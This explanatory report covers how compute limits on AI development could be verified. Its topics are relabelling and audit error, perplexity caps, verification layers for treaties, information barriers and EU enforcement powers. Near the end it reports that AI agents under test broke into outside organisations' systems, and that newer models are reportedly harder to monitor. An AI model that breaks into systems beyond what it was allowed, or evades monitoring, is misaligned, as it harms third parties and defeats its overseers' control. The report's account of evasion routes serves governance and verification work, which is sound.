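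### How the definition changes the result

In the example, the company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 4% for non-capabilities research, a ratio of 16.5 to 1. If it relabels capabilities work that uses 5% of its compute as non-capabilities research, the ratio becomes 61 to 9, or about 6.8 to 1. Its balance appears to have improved by more than half, although its chips are doing the same work.

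A rule on the share of total compute would be less sensitive to relabelling, which only reduces the capabilities share from 66% to 61%. But 5 points would matter much more under a strict cap. If the cap were 15%, a company could mislabel 5 points of capability work and report 15% while using 20%, a third more than the law allowed.

Dean and Larsen reduce the room for relabelling by defining capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They list experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support this work. They acknowledge that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt compute to make its models much more capable.

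Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a workable definition:

- restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially;
- this should remain true if companies change or reframe their work to avoid it;
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work. An exemption for safety research lets companies put their remaining compute into it, and an exemption for customer service spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than exempt work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. If auditors found the definition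 too hard to apply, the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development could be dropped.

A broad definition could reduce safety research. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that also made models more capable would compete with ordinary capability research for the same allowance, and a developer might cut the safety project first.

A legal minimum for safety work, such as a 20% floor, would need its own definition of safety work. Developers would want to label as much work as possible as safety, so a cautious regulator would define it narrowly. "Non-capabilities research" is too broad, because it could include product development that does nothing for safety. The regulator would also have to decide whether safeguards count. If all the non-capabilities research in the example were safety research, the company's safety share would be 4% without safeguards and 8% with them.

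The total behind a percentage also matters, as it did with OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team. Two companies could describe the same level of monitoring with very different percentages if they use different totals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI runs a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring. If that means 20 extra units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring uses 20 of 120 units, or about 17%. In Dean and Larsen's example, safeguards use 4% of all compute, which equals 19% of the compute used to serve customers.

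Simpler rules would avoid some of these disputes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running models they have already trained. Auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research, but safety experiments that involve training would also have to stop. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research and development compute. If the cap included safety research, auditors would again not have to separate the two, but each safety experiment would count against the cap.

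### Publishing and auditing the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publicly disclose its estimated compute allocation every two weeks and explain how it made the estimate and had it audited. The disclosure would also describe possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. For non-capabilities work, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear.

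The random sample would make large-scale mislabelling risky. Suppose a developer has mislabelled 5% of the compute in this category. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one mislabelled project is about

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Readers still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they recognise only half of those they see, the chance of exposure falls to about 53%. In the earlier example, where the company relabelled 5 of the 9 points, about 17 of the 30 descriptions would be of relabelled work, but the company could argue that its classification was reasonable. In that case, a clear definition would help more than a larger sample.

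Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect the risk of liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully themselves.

Dean and Larsen also consider how the process could fail. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead both the auditor and their own leadership. A company might technically follow the rule while moving work to outside computers or describing capability research as something else. The last two especially worry Dean and Larsen because neither requires an explicit lie. They want each report to include a specific statement that the company is doing neither.

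They conclude that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. This figure is an estimate of what stronger auditing could achieve, and was not measured by testing auditors on a company whose true allocation was known.

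How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities share, a company that reports 20% might really be using up to 21.2%, which would be accurate enough for most purposes. If it means 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, the same company might be using up to 26%. A company that reported exactly 15% under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows.

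An error of 6 percentage points would be even worse for a small category. If a company reported using 4% of its compute for non-capabilities research, an auditor could not tell whether the true share was zero or 10%. If the true figures in the example were 60% for capabilities and 10% for non-capabilities research, the ratio would be 6 to 1 instead of 16.5 to 1. An error of that size would distort the ratio about as much as relabelling 5 percentage points.

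Companies that supply computing power could provide some independent evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers can learn about their customers' work without seeing confidential information. Providers already have billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. The paper concludes that they could probably use these to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used. An auditor could compare the provider's totals with the developer's own log.

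The provider could not settle most disputes about classification. Heim and colleagues found that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not verify what type of data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A training run to make a model safer and one to make it better at programming could look the same from outside. Some AI companies also run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with their providers, so the second set of records may not be very independent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that agreements between rival states such as China and the US would need to verify more than total compute or the split between training and inference.

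### What interpretability could add

VCAD relies on logs and audits, but an auditor with access to the models might use interpretability to check some log entries. The uses described here are inferred from experiments on other problems, and Dean and Larsen's procedure does not depend on them.

One use would be to check a declared safety experiment. Suppose a developer logs a fine-tuning run as training a model to refuse requests about weapons, but trained it to write better code instead. The auditor could compare the model's activations before and after the run. As in Minder and colleagues' experiments, this could reveal the run's broad purpose, unless the developer hid it by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

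The auditor would usually have more direct evidence than a comparison of activations, since the log includes the code and datasets for each research job. Repeating part of the run could show whether the developer really used them. Comparing activations would be most useful for choosing which runs to repeat.

None of these checks would settle whether an experiment was safety research. A study of how models cheat on their training tasks might help a developer prevent dangerous behaviour, but it might also help train more capable models. Its classification would depend on the definition of safety research and on what the developer did with the results. The auditor could find out whether a run had made the model more capable by testing the model before and after the run, without looking at its internals.

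An auditor could also check that the model named in the log is the one the developer deployed. If the auditor has the weight files for both, comparing their hashes is enough. If the developer has modified the model, the auditor could use Zhu and colleagues' lineage tests, which detect whether one model's weights come from another's. These tests might show that a model logged as an old, permitted version was built on a newer, restricted one. They would not show how many hours the model had run or what work it had done. Both methods examine the weights, but neither requires understanding what the model computes.

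An auditor could also test the 2% figure for customer-use compute that feeds back into training. Posing as a customer, the auditor could plant canaries in some conversations and check whether a later model had learned them. A negative result would prove little, because the developer might have paraphrased the conversations before training on them. Dean and Larsen count paraphrased exchanges towards the capabilities share, so the log would still have to record them.

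### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

Lifland distinguishes between unconditional limits, such as a permanent 10% cap on research compute, and conditional limits, which depend on a risk assessment or a capability threshold. OpenAI has proposed a conditional limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that AI companies measure progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

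For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Lower scores are better. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, which researchers use scaling laws to predict.

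*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its internal source code. According to the summary of OpenAI's essay in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

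Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute gets the same score, but under a limit on training compute, it could build a stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

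Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and so does not affect the loss.

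Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. It compares open reasoning models with similar perplexity from different dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of private models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to private models, especially because a limit would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into the later stages of training. Under VCAD, by contrast, reinforcement learning to make models more capable would count towards the capabilities share.

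Perplexity and benchmark scores come from a model's outputs, so neither requires interpretability. But to check pretraining loss, an auditor would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gives to each token, and an agreed set of test texts. OpenAI's internal code would be an awkward choice for a shared test, because either OpenAI would have to give the code to competitors or competitors would have to give OpenAI access to their models. A dishonest developer could also submit a weaker version of its model or hide a stronger one. Lifland argues that this is why almost any limit on AI development needs checks on the developer's compute.

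Interpretability might play a larger part in deciding when a company may pass a limit. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company could cite interpretability results as evidence that it had reached a milestone. An outside auditor would then need an agreed test of how well the company understood its models, and the field does not yet have one.

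## Feasibility studies and arms-control precedents for international agreements

Rival governments cannot penalise each other as a regulator can penalise a company, so they have to agree in advance on what each will show. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to continue their talks on AI safety, and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a far more demanding agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. Because the parties would not trust each other, verification is a key part of the plan.

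Most interpretability researchers study models that they or their employers control. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) distinguishes this from external verification, in which another actor runs the system and merely signals that it complies. An outside verifier faces all the developer's technical difficulties and must also determine whether the system it is shown is the one the other actor actually runs.

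### Declared and undeclared uses of compute

Baker and colleagues adapted their verification scheme from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies and governments would declare the large clusters of AI chips they own and how they use them. The declarations would include model weights, data and training code, but the Verifier could examine these only through technology that keeps them confidential. It would then have to check four claims. The last column of the table is an inference from the interpretability experiments, not part of their scheme.

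| Claim | Example of a violation | Could examining a model's internals help? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as described | A developer declares one training run but carries out another | Sometimes, by comparing versions of the model |
| The declared models, data and code have the required properties | A developer openly declares a model that has a forbidden capability | Yes |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | A data centre trains a second model and reports the chips as idle | No |
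| There are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips | A state trains a model at a secret site | No |

Interpretability can help only with declared uses, because inspectors can examine only the models they are given. A state could submit a compliant model and train a prohibited one elsewhere, and even a perfect interpretability tool would not reveal the second.

Suppose inspectors catch 99% of violations in declared models but only 30% of hidden training runs. A state that intends to cheat will hide its training run, so raising the 99% to 99.9% would hardly affect its chance of being caught. The declared model might occasionally provide a clue, for instance if the developer had distilled it from the hidden one, but most distillation tests need a candidate teacher model to compare against, and the inspectors would not have one.

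Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A Verifier could check a rule that applies to 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one that applies to all of it, because a developer could process the remaining 10% with little compute. The scheme might therefore be unable to verify a complete ban on viral gene sequences in training data.

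### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of methods, which they call layers. If fully developed, each layer could check all four claims on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep traces of their own work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
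| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted chips repeat some of it | It needs unsolved technical work and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
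| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

These layers are mainly meant to identify which models, data and code the Prover used, so that the Verifier can test them. None of the layers is a form of interpretability, but interpretability could supply some of the tests.

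The chip-based layer relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key. Unless the chip is tamper-proof, inspectors would also have to make random visits to check that nobody had disabled secure boot.

Network taps do not require changes to the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the Verifier receives cryptographic commitments to the Prover's data. A commitment is a short code that fixes the data without revealing it. The Prover stores the data, and the Verifier can later challenge the Prover to enter a random selection of it into a secure computer. If the Prover has changed the data, the codes will not match. The secure computer releases only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

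Power meters provide less information about each job. If a data centre has 20,000 chips and its meters can estimate their total work to within 5%, the operator could hide the work of 1,000 chips. At an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, those chips could carry out about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Four such data centres working together could hide a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

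Finer electrical measurements might narrow that margin. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current supplied to a chip is consistent with the work its operator declared. The check needs a reference recording of the declared work. If that recording is corrupt, the check can fail without any sign, so the Verifier would have to control or confirm how the Prover made the recording.

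Another approach is to make prohibited training impractical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Chips that train a model together usually have to share gradients, which contain one number for every weight, while a model that answers questions sends out little more than text.

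For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange of gradients is 140 gigabytes. A link that carries one megabyte per second could transmit about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes a token, but would need about 39 hours for one exchange, and a large training run involves many thousands. Without help from outside the group, 128 chips running at the same effective speed as before would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can compress gradients or share them less often, so the bandwidth limit would need a wide margin. Inspectors would need to visit the data centre and monitor the connections, but would not need to see any code or weights.

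### Looking for hidden chips

Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared training by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could follow advanced chips from the factory because few companies make them. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, especially if a developer spreads one training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

States could start inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removed them. They could also locate new chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another computer answer in its place.

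In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose adding methods that do not require the other state's cooperation. Satellite images and intelligence operations can reveal large investments in computing and power, which makes it riskier for a state to leave a site out of its declaration. But they are unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of what its rival's chips are computing.

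### Readiness, time and cost

Scher and Thiergart judge that most methods they examined need years of research and development. An exception is one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can, for instance, compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. States that needed an agreement sooner could accept more intrusive inspections instead.

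Harack and colleagues similarly rate agreements to regulate computations in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". States could already verify agreements to pool resources, for example in a joint research project, because the shared institution would show them how it used the resources.

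The estimates also depend on where the new hardware goes. Security features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread, whereas separate devices attached to networks might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If spreading training this way proves difficult, inspectors will have fewer sites to monitor.

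Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be available first, since neither needs new technology. They warn that a determined state will probably be able to get around the chip-based, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The burden on states is much less certain than the general direction of the work. States might have to replace chips, build trusted clusters, slow their computations or give up some secrecy. Harack and colleagues see many unanswered questions about the cost of large-scale network monitoring.

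The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to the Oxford report and to Baker and colleagues' study. The optimistic timetables also assume that governments will make a serious effort.

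Harack and colleagues emphasise four kinds of technique: unilateral monitoring, features on chips, devices elsewhere in the hardware, and checks involving personnel. Interpretability would fit into the further research they call for on testing whether models, training data and code follow rules, once a secure system provides access to them. Scher and Thiergart similarly treat secure testing of models as a separate goal from monitoring compute, and caution that the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages.

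### Work in 2026

The field grew during 2026. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a workshop where about 40 people planned how to prepare verification for future treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

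In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the government's talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Engineers have also begun building the equipment. Amodo, a hardware company, describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. Both companies would benefit from demand for verification, but a government-funded red team controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so outsiders can learn which methods break. A rack is a single cabinet of servers, so success at this scale would still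 be far from enabling inspectors to monitor a site with tens of thousands of chips.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a cryptographic system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. Under a treaty, such proofs could prevent a developer from submitting one model for inspection and secretly running another in its place. They would not show whether the approved model was dangerous or what the developer was running on its other chips.

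Researchers disagree about which claims to verify first. One option is to confirm that chips run only permitted models, which would support a pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into this option. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Under either plan, states could use interpretability to help decide which models to permit. Hardware would separately monitor whether a data centre complied.

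In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues argue that governments should turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

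A week later, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) stated more bluntly that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research, but this judgement agrees with specialists' estimates that most of the technology is still years away.

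### The 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections

Arms control offers evidence about how states behave when technical checks leave doubt. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they did not agree on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

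*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not scientific findings. To see why the difference mattered, suppose that five of the 50 unexplained tremors in a year are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have about a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have about a 55% chance. Statistics cannot determine whether 55% is enough to protect a country.

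Under an AI treaty, power readings may not distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, just as seismic readings could not always distinguish earthquakes from explosions. States would again have to decide how many follow-up inspections to allow. They might also repeat the 1963 compromise by restricting large training runs, which are easiest to monitor, and leaving out small experiments, which require more intrusive checks.

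More inspections also give inspectors more opportunities to spy. Daley applies arms-control research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access a state needs to confirm another state's compliance can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. AI could make this trade-off worse, because better analysis of the same records would help a Verifier extract secrets as well as detect violations.

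The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. An underground explosion sends shock waves across borders, but a rival that can see a data centre and its power lines from outside cannot tell what the chips are calculating. A nuclear test is also a single event, while a state that misses a secret training run may later face a rival that has copied the resulting model onto every suitable computer it owns.

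Daley adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. But if a lead in AI gave one country a lasting advantage, that country would have much less reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each country declares training runs above a set size and lets the other monitor them. Both could continue developing AI but would be less likely to be caught by surprise.

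### Counting weapons and copying models

Verification has made some ambitious agreements possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with helping to produce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles, and inspectors could watch them being destroyed.

Nobody can destroy a model with the same certainty. A file with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Amodo lists "proof-of-secure-erasure" among the technologies that some verification schemes would need. Such a proof can show that a particular computer has cleared its memory, but not whether someone has kept another copy.

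AI chips resemble missiles more closely than models do. They are physical objects that inspectors can count, and copying a model does not create the chips needed to run or train it on a large scale. This is a good reason for the main studies to concentrate on hardware. However, while a missile's presence at a prohibited base may be enough to prove a violation, chips have many permitted uses, so the Verifier must also find out what the chips in a data centre are doing.

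### The information barrier

Inspectors can check whether a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the weapon's design. In the late 1990s, specialists from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment with an "information barrier" to prevent this. A detector sends its readings to a sealed computer, which checks them against agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a simple signal such as a green or red light.

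Both sides have to trust the equipment. The warhead's owner needs to know that the computer will not leak the measurements, and the inspector needs to know that the owner has not rigged it to give a passing result every time.

A secure test of an AI model would work in much the same way. The Verifier's tests would run on the model inside a protected computer, and only the result would come out. Confirming a match is easier for software than for warheads, because inspectors can show that two model files are identical by comparing their hashes, while two warheads of the same type may give slightly different readings.

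The harder part of using an information barrier for AI is deciding what should turn the inspector's light green. Plutonium has known physical properties, and specialists can agree on a minimum mass, but interpretability researchers have no comparable measurement for deception or dangerous intent. In the auditing game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, probes for deception also responded to a harmless habit of using double negatives. An information barrier around such a probe would protect the model's secrets, but an inspector who saw a red light would have no way to discover that double negatives had caused it.

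### Showing a model to a rival state

A government has good reason to refuse a rival's request to inspect the weights of its best model. If the rival's inspectors copied the weights, their country would gain the results of the entire training effort. Most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights, which are the information that states most want to protect.

Harack and colleagues' main answer is a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. The process would have four steps:

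1. The Prover's own data centre produces commitments to the model, code and data it uses.
2. The Prover sends the encrypted originals to the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the commitments.
3. The neutral data centre runs the Verifier's secret tests on them.
4. Both governments receive the results, but neither can see the other's secrets.

The neutral data centre could show that the Prover had submitted the model it declared, but not that it had declared every model. It would also be a valuable target for spies, who might steal several countries' most advanced models at once if they broke in. The parties would have to agree on where to build it, and consider what would happen if the host country left the treaty and seized it. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a data centre as research still to be done.

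Confidential computing, a set of security features already available on some AI chips, offers another kind of protection by letting two parties combine private information for an agreed purpose. They review the program that will process the information, then each encrypts its data so that only this program, running on specific hardware, can read it. The chip signs the result to show that the approved program produced it. States could also use this technology to make the commitments for a neutral data centre.

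The UK AI Security Institute has already tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it could be applied at scale today. That may be true for a company working with a government institute it trusts. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could hack the current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

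Both governments may also distrust the chip's manufacturer. An American chip could contain a hidden weakness that the United States could exploit, and China would struggle to rule this out. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and techniques that might do so would destroy it. Network devices avoid some of this difficulty because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides make together.

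Some proposals try to keep the model's weights out of the inspection altogether. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong points out that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo also wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold the weights. These approaches suit claims such as "this model produced this answer". Checking compliance with a rule about the model's internal reasoning would still require a test that reads its activations, even if a cryptographic proof revealed only the test's result.

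Restricting the output protects the model, but it also limits what inspectors can learn. A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit, so 10,000 tests could reveal at most 10,000 bits, while the 140-gigabyte model contains more than a trillion. By contrast, a single activation vector of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, contains up to 128,000 bits. A few thousand bits might still reveal a valuable design choice, so the parties would also have to limit what the tests could check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let the Verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights at will, which would rule out some interpretability methods.

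The Verifier would want to keep its tests secret, but the Prover would want to examine them to check that they did not extract secrets. Strict limits on the tests' output would reassure the Prover without revealing the tests themselves. Harack and colleagues also propose "meta-evaluations" to demonstrate that a private test does what its owner claims, although they accept that these evaluations might never be perfect.

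Secure systems work best with tests that the parties write in advance, but people in auditing games usually try one tool, examine the result and then choose the next step. With fixed tests alone, inspectors could run an agreed probe on a rival's model but could not follow up a surprising result. Baker and colleagues think that a secure system might allow people or AI agents to investigate step by step, but human investigators would make it harder to keep the model confidential.

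## Access, trade secrets and proof in regulatory and court practice

A government cannot make a rival state hand over a model, but it can demand one from companies that sell to its citizens. The European Commission has had this power over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Even with access, the Commission has to prove that a developer broke the law before fining it, and the developer can challenge the evidence in court.

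### The European Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has three main powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says they are designed to escalate.

The Office normally begins with documents. It can request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, regardless of what the model contains.

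The Office can also evaluate the model itself, on two grounds listed on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check whether a developer has complied with the Act, but only if the information it requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. So if the Office suspected that a developer had left a source out of its training summary, it would have to ask for the records before it asked for the weights.

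Finally, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That appears to require less evidence than proving a violation, so an interpretability finding might justify such a request even if it could not support a fine.

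The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

### Access to weights and activations

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the access the Commission can demand may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during use. This seems broad enough to cover reading activations with a probe and switching off components in circuit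 analysis. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluation, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train the next model to pass them.

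The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation's list of examples does not include earlier checkpoints, which an inspector would need for most forms of model diffing. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that it covers earlier checkpoints. The Commission could also request them as additional information under Article 91. Nobody has yet tested either approach in court.

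The Commission may struggle to use these powers fully. Before they took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, aiming to have it operational by 2027.

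The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider their independence, including any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations have examined the most powerful models, and most of those did so by working with the developers.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

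The first major test of the Act concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission was investigating both companies by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

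The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month.

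No enforcement step made public by then had relied on an analysis of a model's internals. The known steps were all requests for information, and the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Most of the Commission's questions were about the companies' conduct. Analyzing an agent's weights might help explain why the agent attacked another company's computers, but it could not show whether OpenAI had isolated the test properly or how quickly its staff responded.

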